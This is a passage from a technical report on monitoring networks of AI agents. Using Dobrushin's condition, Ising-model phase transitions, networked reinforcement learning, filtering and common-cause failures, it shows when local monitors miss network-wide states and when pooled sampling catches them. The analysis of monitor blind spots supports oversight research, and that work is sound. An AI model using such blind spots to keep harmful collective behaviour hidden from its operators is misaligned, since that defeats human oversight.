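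The variance also puts only a loose limit on how often rare extremes occur. With 10,000 agents and χ = 5, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its average, guarantees only that the share on A is 10 or more points from its average at most 1.25% of the time. The true figure is usually far lower, but the variance alone doesn't prove it. For a network that makes a consequential decision every hour, 1.25% would mean one bad decision every 80 hours on average. Small clusters of failing agents can also go unnoticed by someone looking only at the network-wide rate. If there is a one in 10,000 chance at any moment that a given agent and all its neighbours are failing together, a network of 10,000 agents has one such cluster on average. A radius-1 monitor on the agent at its centre would detect it.

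The bound on χ also requires influence to run in both directions. Suppose all 10,000 agents read a feed that none of them can change, and switching the feed's message raises each agent's probability of picking A by 0.1. Each agent's row adds up to 0.1, so Dobrushin's condition holds easily. Yet when the feed switches, the share of agents picking A rises by 10 percentage points at once, however many agents there are. The section on shared causes covers such cases.

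### A chain of agents

For a long row of agents, each linked to the agent on either side, we can calculate exactly how dependence fades and compare it with Dobrushin's bound. Let the agents have no bias, and let $\beta$ be the strength of each link, which is the coupling $J$ divided by the number of neighbours. For an agent with $a$ neighbours on A and $b$ on B, $\beta(a - b)$ then replaces $h + J m_i$ in the earlier formula for P(A).

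A neighbour has the most influence when its change turns a split between the two neighbours into agreement. This changes the probability by ½ tanh(2β), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1. With two neighbours, the row adds up to tanh(2β), which is always less than 1, so Dobrushin's condition holds in a chain no matter how strongly the agents follow their neighbours.

The exact correlation takes three steps.

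1. In the long run, the probability of any arrangement of As and Bs is proportional to $e^{\beta}$ for each link whose two agents agree, times $e^{-\beta}$ for each link whose agents disagree. This is the only distribution that fits the revision rule above.
2. The first agent's choice, together with a list of which links agree, determines the whole chain. The links are therefore independent of one another, and each agrees with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$.
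3. Score a link +1 if it agrees and −1 if it doesn't, which gives an average score of tanh β. Two agents d links apart hold the same option exactly when the scores between them multiply to +1, so their correlation is the product of d average scores.

This gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(s_i, s_{i+d}) = (\tanh\beta)^d$$

The correlation length, over which the correlation falls by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, is −1/ln(tanh β). It grows smoothly with β and is always finite. Adding up the correlations on both sides gives the susceptibility of a long chain, $e^{2\beta}$. The table compares a weak and a strong coupling.

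| Chain of agents without bias | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours agree | 73% of the time | 98% of the time |
| Correlation length | 1.3 links | 27 links |
| A radius-2 monitor sees five agents that all agree | 29% of the time | 93% of the time |
| Probability that an agent is on A if the agents three links away on both sides are on A | 60% | 99.7% |
| Radius beyond which the outside matters by at most one point | 6 | 144 |
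| Standard deviation of the share on A, 10,000 agents | 0.8 points | 3.7 points |

At β = 2, a small radius fails in two ways. Most radius-2 monitors see only agents that agree, even though the whole chain is split almost evenly between A and B, in stretches that average about 56 agents. Testing five agents in isolation would also mislead operators. The middle agent would be on A half the time, but in the network its probability of being on A can range from 0.3% to 99.7%, depending on the two agents just outside the view. A chain changes gradually as β rises from 0.5 to 2, so a small radius can fail without a phase transition.

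Pooling the monitors' counts corrects the first mistake if the chain is much longer than the correlation length. In a chain of 10,000 agents, the total will show that the options are nearly balanced. In a chain of 100 agents with β = 2, the share of agents on A has a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. The network may be almost unanimous at any given moment, and operators could easily mistake this for a lasting consensus.

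Dobrushin's bound is correct for both chains, but it greatly overestimates how far influence spreads in the second. At β = 2, the row sum is 0.9993, so the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 1,490 links, while the actual influence falls by that factor every 27 links.

### A grid with four neighbours

Now place the agents on a square grid, each linked to the four beside it. The largest influence again comes from tipping an even split, and again equals ½ tanh(2β), but the row now has four such entries. Dobrushin's condition becomes

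$$2\tanh(2\beta) < 1$$

which holds when β is below about 0.275. In terms of behaviour, an agent with three of its four neighbours on A must pick A less than 75% of the time. The agent in the earlier example, which did so 70% of the time, passes.

Even within this range, the bound can require a large radius. At β = 0.1, a monitor needs a radius of 4, which covers 41 agents, to reduce the error to one point. At β = 0.2, it needs a radius of 16, which covers 545 agents.

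The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Correlations on a large grid keep fading until β reaches about 0.441, where the phase transition described in the next section occurs. Between 0.275 and 0.441, a failed test doesn't mean that local monitoring is inadequate. The test is too strict because each entry of the matrix assumes the worst arrangement of the other agents, however rare, and adding up the entries treats these worst cases as simultaneous. Rebeschini and van Handel warn that the threshold in their theorem, which they prove with Dobrushin's method, is almost certainly far from the best possible and shouldn't guide decisions about specific systems.

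The condition typically holds only when agents depend weakly on one another, as Yin and Khemani (2026) point out in *Fast mixing and thermal phases from strong decay of correlations*. In a magnet, a high temperature or a strong external field weakens dependence. For agents, a strong bias corresponds to a strong field. On a grid with β = 0.4 and no bias, the rows add up to 1.33 and the condition fails. If each agent has a bias of h = 2, so that it picks A 98% of the time when its neighbours are split, the rows add up to 0.91 and the condition holds.

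The condition is also harder to meet for language-model agents, because they influence one another through free text and not just through a choice of A or B. If even one possible message from agent j would make agent i certain to change its answer, the entry for that pair is 1 and the condition fails, even if j never sends it. Operators would have to take the maximum over only the messages that agents actually exchange, and the guarantee would then cover only those messages. The later section on measurement explains how to estimate influences from logs.

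### Weak and strong spatial mixing

Mathematicians distinguish two forms of fading influence. Under weak spatial mixing, the values held by agents on a region's edge have little effect on an agent inside the region when the whole edge is far from that agent. Under strong spatial mixing, the effect of changing one edge agent's value fades with distance from that edge agent, even if other edge agents, fixed at arbitrary values, are close to the agent being affected.

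This matters when operators freeze some agents, for example by pausing them or pinning them to one answer. Under weak mixing alone, influence might still travel far along the border between frozen and free agents, but Dobrushin's condition rules this out. In the argument with two copies, a frozen agent holds the same option in both, so its $p_k$ is 0 and it can only reduce the differences around it.

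Yin and Khemani study a condition between these two. Roughly, fixing a distant region of any size to any pattern must barely change an agent's surroundings. They prove that if this holds throughout as the couplings rise smoothly from zero to their actual values, the network settles at a rate that does not depend on its size. Their result covers grids of any fixed dimension and agents with any number of options, at every coupling below the phase transition. Networks can therefore recover quickly from disturbances even at couplings well above the range where Dobrushin's condition applies.

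### Local policies in networked reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers who apply it to networks have to work out how far from an agent they must look to judge how well it is doing, and the designer of a local monitor faces much the same question.

In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) consider networks of agents such as traffic lights or wireless transmitters. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and current state, and on the current states of its neighbours. An agent's Q-value is the total discounted reward it can expect, given the states and actions of the whole network. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A full table of Q-values has exponentially many entries, so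 they want to replace each agent's table with one that covers only agents within r links of it.

Their first result requires no limit on how strongly the agents influence one another. News travels one link per step, so anything outside radius r needs r + 1 steps to arrive. If rewards lie between 0 and R, everything the agent earns from then on is worth at most

$$\frac{R\,\gamma^{\,r+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

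and the error of the smaller table cannot exceed this.

The guarantee may be useless in practice. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, Q-values run from 0 to 100. An error of at most 1 requires 100 × 0.99^(r+1) ≤ 1, which gives a radius of 458 links. A square grid of 10,000 agents is 198 links from corner to corner, so the monitor would have to cover the whole grid. Discounting reduces the influence of distant agents only because it gives less weight to the distant future, so an operator who cares about harm next month cannot choose a small γ just to make monitoring easier.

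The guarantee is weaker still when agents can see further. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, note that if each agent bases its actions on everyone within k links, a disturbance can travel k + 1 links per step. Letting agents see their immediate neighbours therefore roughly doubles the required radius. Their analysis assumes any faster decay, and they say a condition like Dobrushin's would have to be checked separately.

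Without discounting, influence may not decay with distance at all. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that networks of this kind can encode hard puzzles, such as colouring a map so that no two neighbouring regions match, where a choice in one corner can affect what is possible in another. But if each row of the influence matrix sums to at most ρ < 1, the error is at most Rρ^(r+1)/(1 − ρ), even without discounting. They also report that decay was common in networks they generated at random.

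When both effects are present, each additional link multiplies the error by ργ. With ρ = 0.8 and the same γ, R and permitted error as before, the required radius falls from 458 links to 6. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the limit on influence.

These rows have an entry that the A/B network lacks, for the effect of an agent's current state on its own next state. This entry is 1 for an agent that remembers everything, because two different memories now lead to two different memories later. Such an agent breaks the condition even if its neighbours hardly affect it. Language-model agents with long conversation histories or permanent notes have this problem, unless the analysis tracks only the part of their state that affects behaviour.

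Alfano and Rebeschini (2021), in *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend these results to networks where every agent can influence every other, provided the influence falls exponentially with distance. They also require the agents' decision rules to have a similar property. Their agents communicate only within a fixed radius, yet come close to the best policy for the whole network. The loss from communicating locally shrinks exponentially as the radius grows and does not depend on the number of agents.

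Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare agents that see only as far as r links away with a central controller that sees the whole network. They prove that the performance gap shrinks as a power of r. This is slower than exponential decay, so high precision may need a large radius. In a simulated spreading process, where the best action depended on the state of the whole network, localized policy iteration performed well even outside the conditions the theorem covers.

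All these theorems measure a network's performance by the average of its agents' individual rewards. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Ying, Ding and colleagues, 2023) allows each agent's score to be a complicated function of how often it visits each state, such as one that rewards variety, and the error from looking only locally still falls exponentially with the radius. But it still averages the scores over the agents. A rule such as "all payments to this customer must stay under $40" isn't such an average, so none of the guarantees covers it. The agents in all these papers are also mathematical models or small simulated controllers, not language models.

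### Estimating a hidden state from local observations

Rebeschini and van Handel study a problem even closer to monitoring. An observer wants to track the hidden state of a large system, such as the weather, from noisy measurements at many places. The standard method, a particle filter, simulates many possible versions of the system and gives more weight to those that fit the latest measurements. In a large system, almost no version fits the measurements everywhere, and the number of versions needed grows exponentially with the size of the system.

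Their remedy is to divide the network into blocks and update each block using only its own measurements. When the interactions are weak enough, the error at a given place is at most a constant times

$$e^{-\beta_1 d} + \frac{e^{\beta_2 K}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where d is the distance to the edge of the block, K is the number of places in the largest block, M is the number of simulated versions, and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. The first term is the cost of ignoring the other blocks, and the second is the cost of using a limited number of simulations. Larger blocks reduce the first term for places near the middle but increase the second everywhere. Neither term depends on the size of the whole network or on how long the filter has been running.

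Companies and departments that keep separate logs divide a network of agents into similar blocks. The theorem suggests that their estimates will be worst for the agents that deal with outsiders, because the first term is about 1 near a block's edge and guarantees nothing there. Radius-r monitors should avoid this weakness because they centre a separate view on each agent. Rebeschini and van Handel propose something similar but leave open whether such a filter can achieve the same error everywhere.

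They also warn that when someone infers agents' conditions from observations, dependence can fade with distance in the network but not in the observer's estimates, because learning one fact can make two previously unrelated things informative about each other. For instance, if an operator knows only that exactly one of two distant agents made an error, finding that one made no error shows that the other did. The proof for the block filter therefore has to establish separately that dependence fades in the filter's estimates.

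## When influence does not fade: phase transitions

Iron stops being magnetic above about 770 °C. Below that temperature, its atoms can line up and stay lined up, even though each atom responds only to those nearby. A network of agents can behave the same way. If the agents follow their neighbours closely enough, the whole network can settle on A or B and stay there, and agents then remain dependent however far apart they are.

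Physicists study this with the Ising model, in which atoms that point up or down replace the previous section's unbiased agents. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022) recounts its history. In 1925, Ernst Ising solved the model for a chain of atoms, found no lasting majority at any coupling strength, and wrongly guessed that the same was true of grids. Rudolf Peierls disproved that guess in 1936.

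### Why a grid can hold a majority

If all the agents along the outer edge of a square grid with link strength β stay on A, Peierls' argument gives an upper bound on how often the agent at the centre is on B.

1. If the central agent is on B, it belongs to an island of Bs. A closed loop around the island crosses only links whose two agents disagree.
2. Now switch every agent inside the loop. Links inside the loop don't change, because both their agents switch, but the k links that the loop crosses now agree. This makes the arrangement $e^{2\beta k}$ times more probable. Any particular loop of length k therefore occurs with probability at most $e^{-2\beta k}$.
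3. At most $k\,3^{k-1}$ loops of length k surround the centre. The shortest has length 4, and every length is even.
4. Adding up all the loops gives

$$P(\text{centre on B}) \le \sum_{k=4,6,8,\dots} k\,3^{k-1}\,e^{-2\beta k}$$

With β = 1, the sum is below 0.05 and does not depend on the size of the grid. The central agent therefore matches the edge agents at least 95% of the time, whether they hold A or B, even if the edge is a million links away.

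The argument fails for a chain because an island of Bs has only two ends, so it creates two disagreeing links whether it contains five agents or five thousand. Long islands therefore form easily and break up any majority. *Local redundancies are necessary for long-lived memories in finite spatial dimensions* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the boundaries between regions are points in a chain but loops in a grid, and that large loops are rare when the coupling is strong.

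### The threshold on a grid

Later work found the exact coupling at which a majority becomes possible on a very large grid:

$$\beta_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.4407$$

At this value, an agent with three of its four neighbours on A picks A 85% of the time. Below it, the options balance in the long run. Above it, the size of the order parameter m is

$$|m| = \bigl(1 - \sinh(2\beta)^{-4}\bigr)^{1/8}$$

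where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Lars Onsager announced this formula and Chen-Ning Yang proved it. At β = 0.6 it gives 0.974, so about 98.7% of the agents hold the same option. The table follows a very large grid through the threshold, using other exact results for the same model.

| β | Neighbours agree | Share on the leading option | Distance over which fluctuations fade by a factor of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
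| 0.30 | 68% | 50% | 1.6 links |
| 0.40 | 78% | 50% | 6 links |
| 0.43 | 83% | 50% | 23 links |
| 0.45 | 88% | 87% | 14 links |
| 0.60 | 98% | 98.7% | 0.9 links |

Between β = 0.43 and β = 0.45, agreement between neighbours rises by about five percentage points, while the leading option's share jumps from half to 87%. A monitor that records only how often neighbours agree would show a modest change and miss the much larger shift across the network.

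The last column measures the distance over which agents' departures from the current average are correlated. This distance grows without limit as β approaches the threshold from either side. At the threshold, the correlation no longer fades exponentially. According to *Conformal Measure Ensembles and Planar Ising Magnetization* (2020), it falls as the distance between agents to the power −1/4, so two agents have to be sixteen times further apart for their correlation to halve.

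Above the threshold the network has long-range order: the correlation between two agents never falls to zero, however far apart they are. At β = 0.6 it levels off at about 0.95 (the square of 0.974) when calculated over both possible majorities. Logs from a single run usually cover only one majority, and in such logs the correlation between agents' fluctuations fades within about one link. This is faster than at β = 0.3, where the network has only one long-run state. Short-range correlations in a log therefore do not rule out that the network could have settled on the other option.

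Testing a block of agents in isolation also fails at every radius. At coupling β = 0.6, an agent deep inside a large block holds A 98.7% of the time if the agents around the block all hold A, and 1.3% of the time if they all hold B. Dobrushin's condition would rule this out, but it does not hold at this coupling.

The same threshold determines how long the network's starting state affects it. According to *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* (2010), the time a grid takes to settle does not depend on its size below the threshold, grows as a power of its side length at the threshold, and grows exponentially above it. *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations* (2021) attributes the exponential time to the switch from one majority to the other, since a grid that starts with every agent on A almost always takes exponentially long to reach a B majority.

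Suppose a grid of 100 × 100 agents at β = 0.6 has its left edge connected to its right edge and its top to its bottom, so that every agent has four neighbours. To change its majority, the grid has to pass through arrangements with two boundaries right across it, which together cross at least 200 links. By a rough calculation, such arrangements are about $10^{50}$ times less probable than a settled majority, so the grid will not switch by chance within any realistic time.

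### Two thresholds on a tree

The threshold depends on more than the number of neighbours. A loop-free tree in which every agent again has four neighbours has two thresholds, and which one applies depends on what the distant agents hold.

As in the chain, each link passes on a fraction tanh β of any correlation. About $3^d$ agents lie at distance d from a chosen agent. If they all hold A, their combined effect on it is roughly $(3\tanh\beta)^d$, which shrinks with distance only when tanh β is below 1/3 (β below 0.347). If they hold an ordinary mixture of As and Bs, most of their effects cancel, and the remainder grows only as the square root of their number. The total is then roughly $(\sqrt{3}\tanh\beta)^d$, which shrinks with distance when β is below about 0.658.

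*Glauber dynamics on trees* gives the exact thresholds when each agent has b neighbours further out, here b = 3:

$$\beta_0 = \tfrac12\ln\frac{b+1}{b-1} \approx 0.347, \qquad \beta_1 = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\sqrt b+1}{\sqrt b-1} \approx 0.658$$

Below a coupling of 0.347, a monitor with a large enough radius can ignore everything outside its view, whatever the outside agents do. Between 0.347 and 0.658, it can do so only while nothing aligns the distant agents. An announcement that puts all of them on A, for example, would affect the agent at the centre at any distance. Above 0.658, even an ordinary arrangement of distant agents affects the central agent at any distance, so ignoring them causes errors at every radius. *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008) proves that with five or more options instead of two, ordinary arrangements can matter even below the coupling that the square-root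 calculation gives.

Operators of a real network should usually worry about the lower threshold. A finite tree has ends, where agents have only one neighbour. For every agent to have four, some links must form loops, and agents can then align one another without any announcement. *Kawasaki dynamics beyond the uniqueness threshold* (2023) reports that in large random networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, a network-wide majority appears at the lower threshold. According to *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs* (2009), what local monitors would see in such networks over the long run looks like an even mixture of views from a tree whose distant agents all hold A and a tree whose distant agents all hold B. This arrangement, which was exceptional in the tree, is therefore normal in these networks.

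At β = 0.4, for example, agents on a large square grid split evenly between the options. If we rearrange the links at random but keep four per agent, the tree calculation predicts that about 87% of the agents will hold the same option. Each agent still follows the same rule for responding to its neighbours and has the same number of links, so auditing individual agents or counting their links would miss the difference.

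### The split grid

In the wrapped grid of 100 × 100 agents, a rule might limit each option to at most 60% of the agents, perhaps because the options are two suppliers with limited stock. The all-A grid breaks this rule because every agent holds A, while the split grid satisfies it because the 50 columns on the left hold A and the 50 on the right hold B.

In the split grid, a radius-1 monitor detects disagreement only if its agent is in one of the four columns next to a boundary. These columns contain 400 agents, so the other 9,600 monitors (96%) each see five agents that all agree. Even at radius 5, 80% of views are unanimous, and some remain unanimous until the radius reaches 25, when each view covers 1,301 agents.

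Monitors that give separate verdicts cannot enforce the 60% rule. To catch the all-A grid, at least one monitor would have to raise an alarm when it sees only As. But the boundaries of a split grid could lie anywhere, including far enough from that monitor that it still sees only As. It would then raise a false alarm about a network that follows the rule.

A single local view can give little information about whether a network is unanimous or split. Suppose a monitor sits at a random position in a network. If the network is unanimous, with A and B equally likely, the monitor sees all As half the time and all Bs half the time. If the network is split, suppose it sees all As 48% of the time, all Bs 48%, and a mixture 4%. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.04, so by the earlier bound on detectors, no rule for judging one view can have a detection rate more than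 four percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

Operators can tell the two grids apart by pooling the monitors' reports and counting the As, which gives 10,000 in the all-A grid and 5,000 in the split grid. They don't need all the monitors. Ten at random positions always agree in the all-A grid, but agree only once in 512 times in the split grid. The monitors must be spread out, because ten next to one another would nearly always agree in both.

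Occasional dissent makes little difference to whether a sample can reveal a majority. At β = 0.6, a sample of 100 agents contains about 99 on A if the network has an A majority, and about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, if the network is split. An alarm that goes off when more than 75 of the sampled agents hold the same option would almost never be wrong.

### Local rules and history

Split grids like this one often arise without anyone arranging them. Olejarz, Krapivsky and Redner (2012), in *Fate of 2D Kinetic Ferromagnets and Critical Percolation Crossing Probabilities*, simulated wrapped grids whose agents (atoms in the original) started with random choices. Each agent always sides with the majority of its neighbours and tosses a coin when there is a tie. In about 34% of runs on large grids, the agents form straight stripes of A and B, which never change because every agent on a boundary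 has three neighbours on its own side. In another 4% or so, they form diagonal stripes, which eventually disappear but last much longer than other temporary patterns. Nearly all the remaining runs end in unanimity, equally often on A and on B.

If agents sometimes go against their neighbours, the boundaries between straight stripes can also wander until they meet and one option takes over. The split at β = 0.6 is therefore temporary, though it may last a long time. A majority lasts far longer.

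Every run used the same agents with the same rule, and the starting choices differed only by chance. The local rules determine which collective states are possible, and the one the network reaches depends on its history. An operator could know every agent's rule and the entire influence matrix and still not know whether the network is on A, on B or split. To find out, the operator would have to count the agents' current choices.

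Olejarz and colleagues note that on a very large grid without noise, any initial imbalance decides the outcome, because the majority's regions eventually take over the whole grid. A default setting that starts 52% of the agents on A could therefore leave all of them on A, even though no agent prefers it. Operators who always test a network with the same defaults may never see its other possible states.

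### Inference with a phase transition of its own

In the cases so far, the network's past continues to affect its later states. An observer's conclusions can depend on the past forever even when the network's later states do not. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (Rebeschini and van Handel, 2014) begins with a single coin. Someone tosses it every round and tells an observer only whether the result matches the previous one. If the observer knows the first result, they can work out all the later ones from these reports. Otherwise, each later result remains a 50–50 guess, even though the first toss has no effect on any other.

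With one coin, this difference disappears if any reports are wrong. If the error rate is 1%, an observer who knew the first result has only a 57% chance of naming the result 100 rounds later, and the advantage over guessing keeps shrinking.

Rebeschini and van Handel then replace the coin with an endless row of sites, which can stand for agents. Each agent picks A or B by a fresh coin toss every round, independently of the others. Each round, the observer receives two reports on every agent, one on whether the agent's choice matches its previous choice and one on whether it matches the current choice of the agent to its right. Each report is wrong with probability p.

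An observer who knew all the starting choices provably keeps an advantage forever when p is small enough, but the advantage fades exponentially when p is close enough to ½. The agents behave identically in both cases, and only the reliability of the reports differs.

The proof for small p uses Peierls' argument again. The choices form a grid, with agents along one side and rounds along the other, and each report concerns one link in it. If the observer knows the first round, any later mistake must belong to an island of mistaken conclusions. An island is plausible only if many of the reports along its boundary are wrong, and larger islands need more wrong reports. With a single coin, by contrast, one wrong report is enough to reverse every conclusion after it, just as one disagreeing link can separate two long stretches of a chain.

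The inequalities in the proof guarantee that the influence of the starting choices lasts only for error rates below about 0.007%, and that it fades only for rates above about 49.4%. Rebeschini and van Handel don't expect such estimates to be realistic. They believe a single threshold separates the two cases, but could not prove it. In any finite row with some errors, the influence eventually fades, but the time this takes grows rapidly with the number of agents.

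The cause is a symmetry in the reports. Accurate reports would be the same if every agent had chosen the opposite option in every round. Operators would face this problem if their logs recorded only events such as "agent 7 changed its answer" or "agent 7 disagrees with agent 8". A single snapshot of the agents' choices would then keep helping operators indefinitely if it were accurate, or keep misleading them if it had the two options swapped.

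Logging the choices themselves, even with errors, removes the symmetry. Rebeschini and van Handel conjecture that the observer's conclusions then stop depending on the distant past whenever the network's state does. They prove a version of this for networks that run in continuous time and follow the same rules at every location.

The number of observations also matters. *Conditional Ergodicity in Infinite Dimension* (Tong and van Handel, 2014) shows that under mild conditions the problem doesn't arise when an observer takes a limited set of noisy readings from a very large system, such as the speed of a fluid at a few fixed points. The endless row differs because reports arrive from every part of it, and checking each one against its neighbours keeps the starting information useful.

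### Finite networks

A network of AI agents is finite, so its majority strengthens over a range of couplings rather than at an exact threshold. If every agent has some chance of going against its neighbours, the network will eventually leave any state it is in. An operator needs to know whether this will happen while the network is still in use. The calculation that gave a factor of $10^{50}$ for 100 × 100 agents gives only about 100,000 for 10 × 10 agents at the same coupling. The smaller grid might therefore change its majority after something like 100,000 rounds, or about a day if every agent revises its choice roughly once a second.

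Like the chain of 100 agents in the previous section, a small grid can look ordered when a larger one would not. At β = 0.43, fluctuations extend over about 23 links, so most agents in a 10 × 10 grid will often be on the same option. As Duminil-Copin explains, a system much smaller than its correlation length looks as if it were exactly at the threshold. An operator who scales up a small pilot could therefore see its apparent consensus disappear.

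### Bias

Duminil-Copin describes a theorem by Tsung-Dao Lee and Yang which implies that the Ising model has no phase transition if every agent is biased in the same direction, even slightly. The network then has one long-run state, and its majority changes smoothly as the coupling rises.

Even when agents have only a weak bias, a monitor may have to watch a very large region. Suppose the agents are biased towards A, but every agent outside a square block holds B. The pull from outside grows with the length of the block's edge, while the total bias inside grows with its area. Small blocks therefore follow the outside agents, and only large ones follow their own bias. At β = 0.6 and h = 0.01, an agent with evenly split neighbours picks A 50.5% of the time. By a rough calculation, a block must then be about 100 agents wide to follow its own bias.

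Yin and Khemani use a similar example to distinguish ordinary dependence from the worst case. With a weak bias towards A, nearly all the arrangements that occur have an A majority, and knowing the states of distant agents should tell an observer almost nothing about a small region. But in the rare event that all the agents outside the region hold B, the region switches to B too. Measurements of ordinary behaviour would not reveal this. For the same reason, a network that starts on B can stay in that state, called a metastable state, for a long time even though its agents lean towards A.

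Experiments on language models disagree about how much bias matters. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) found that bias far outweighed coupling on grids of small models. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted an Ising-type model to thousands of groups and found them in the ordered regime.

### Agents that do not obey equilibrium physics

The exact results also assume detailed balance, which means that in the long run every change happens as often as its reverse. The revision rule satisfies this when influence is equally strong in both directions along each link. AI agents may not meet this condition, for example when a coding agent follows a planner that never reads its replies.

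The evidence for detailed balance is mixed. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025) measured how often language models inside agents move from one generated state to another, and reported a tendency towards detailed balance. De Nobili found signs that some models on a grid violate it. Even if each agent's own steps satisfied detailed balance, the interactions between agents might not.

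A rule devised by the mathematician Andrei Toom shows that losing detailed balance does not make a network safer. Each agent on a grid holds A or B, and adopts the majority among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. In a square island of Bs among As, the agent at the north-east corner sees A in both directions, so it switches to A. The agents to its south and west switch next, and the island wears away from that corner. If all the agents revise together and there is no noise, a 20 × 20 island disappears in 39 rounds, whether it is made of Bs among As or As among Bs.

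Both majorities can therefore survive even when errors favour one option. *Generic phase coexistence in the totally asymmetric kinetic Ising model* (2017) notes that in equilibrium, two ordered states can coexist only when the bias is exactly zero. Under Toom's rule, they coexist over a range of noise and bias. *Generic two-phase coexistence in nonequilibrium systems* adds that a majority can be truly stable against a fairly large bias towards the other option. According to *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026), the time a majority lasts grows exponentially with the side length of the grid. One-way influence can thus preserve a bad collective state that bias would eventually remove if influence ran both ways.

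Stripes can survive without detailed balance too. *Freezing in stripe states for kinetic Ising models* (2018) finds that, under a noise-free rule with directed influence, stripes sloping one way are unstable, while stripes sloping the other way block any further change.

The thresholds of 0.441, 0.347 and 0.658 therefore shouldn't serve as safety limits for language-model agents, whose networks have other shapes and whose responses need not follow the Ising formula. The finding that one local rule can allow several lasting states is more robust, since it holds both with and without detailed balance, though a strong enough bias can leave only one such state. The comparison between the all-A grid and the split grid depends only on what each monitor can see, so it applies however agents reach those two arrangements.

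## Shared causes: agents that fail together without interacting

The networks in the previous section synchronized because agents followed one another. Agents can also fail together when none of them affects any other, because they all depend on the same thing. If 1,000 agents run on one model and that model mishandles a certain input, every agent that receives the input may fail. A shared model, prompt, tool or data source that has this effect is called a common cause.

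Distance on the communication graph gives no information about this kind of dependence. A prompt that every agent reads but none can change is not a link, because no agent can affect another through it. Yet a shared prompt can make two agents as dependent as neighbours, even if they are a hundred links apart or have no path between them. Operators could add the prompt to the graph as a point, but then any two agents that read it would be two links apart, and a radius-2 monitor would have to cover them all. A model's bias is also a common cause for the agents that run on it, and it outweighed coupling in De Nobili's grid experiments.

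### A thousand agents and one trigger

Suppose each of 1,000 agents is failing 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about ten are failing at any moment, with a standard deviation of about three. The probability that 50 or more are failing at once is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, so it will never happen in practice.

Now suppose that a shared trigger, such as a garbled data feed, is present 2% of the time. While it is present, each agent fails with probability 30%, and otherwise with probability 0.41%. Each agent's average is the same as before:

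$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.0041 \approx 0.01$$

But about 300 agents now fail whenever the trigger is present, so 50 or more fail at once about 2% of the time.

Dobrushin's condition holds here, as it did for the shared feed, but the susceptibility is large, so local failure rates don't predict the network-wide rate. The failures of any two agents have a correlation of 0.17, whatever the distance between them. If k agents all have the same correlation c with one another, their average varies as much as that of

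$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

independent agents. For the 1,000 agents this effective number is about 5.7, and adding more agents can never raise it above 1/c, which is about 5.8. The share of agents that are failing has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if they were independent.

An operator who tests all 1,000 agents at a single moment has a 98% chance of missing the trigger and so measuring a failure rate of about 0.41%. Testing one agent at 500 separate moments would catch the trigger about ten times, but would not show that the other agents fail at the same moments.

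A radius-0 monitor that detects a failure gets no sign of anything unusual, since its agent fails 1% of the time anyway. Yet 60% of an agent's failures occur while the trigger is present, when about 300 agents are failing. Pooled counts reveal these mass failures immediately, provided that each monitor can detect its own agent's failures. In a random sample of 50 agents, about 15 fail when the trigger is present, and usually none fail otherwise.

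The correlation between pairs of agents does not determine how large a mass failure will be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model in which agents all succeed or fail together with probability ρ and act independently the rest of the time. Here ρ is the correlation between two agents, not the row sum of the influence matrix. With ρ = 0.17 and a failure rate of 1%, all 1,000 agents fail together about 0.17% of the time. The pairwise correlation is the same as in the trigger example, but mass failures are about a twelfth as frequent and more than three times as large.

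### Hard cases and shared instructions

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, hoping that one team's mistakes would not be another's. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the standard explanation of why this can disappoint, due to Eckhardt and Lee. Some test cases are hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a given case. Two versions written separately then both fail on a random case with probability

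$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where E is the average over cases. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra cost of cases that differ in difficulty. In the example of the 1,000 agents, moments take the place of test cases and θ is 30% or 0.41%. Two agents therefore fail together 0.18% of the time, 18 times as often as if they were independent.

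In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, using AI agents in place of human programmers. The agents, which used various models and three programming languages, wrote programs for a missile-defence decision from the same specification without exchanging messages. The 48 programs that passed an entry test then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

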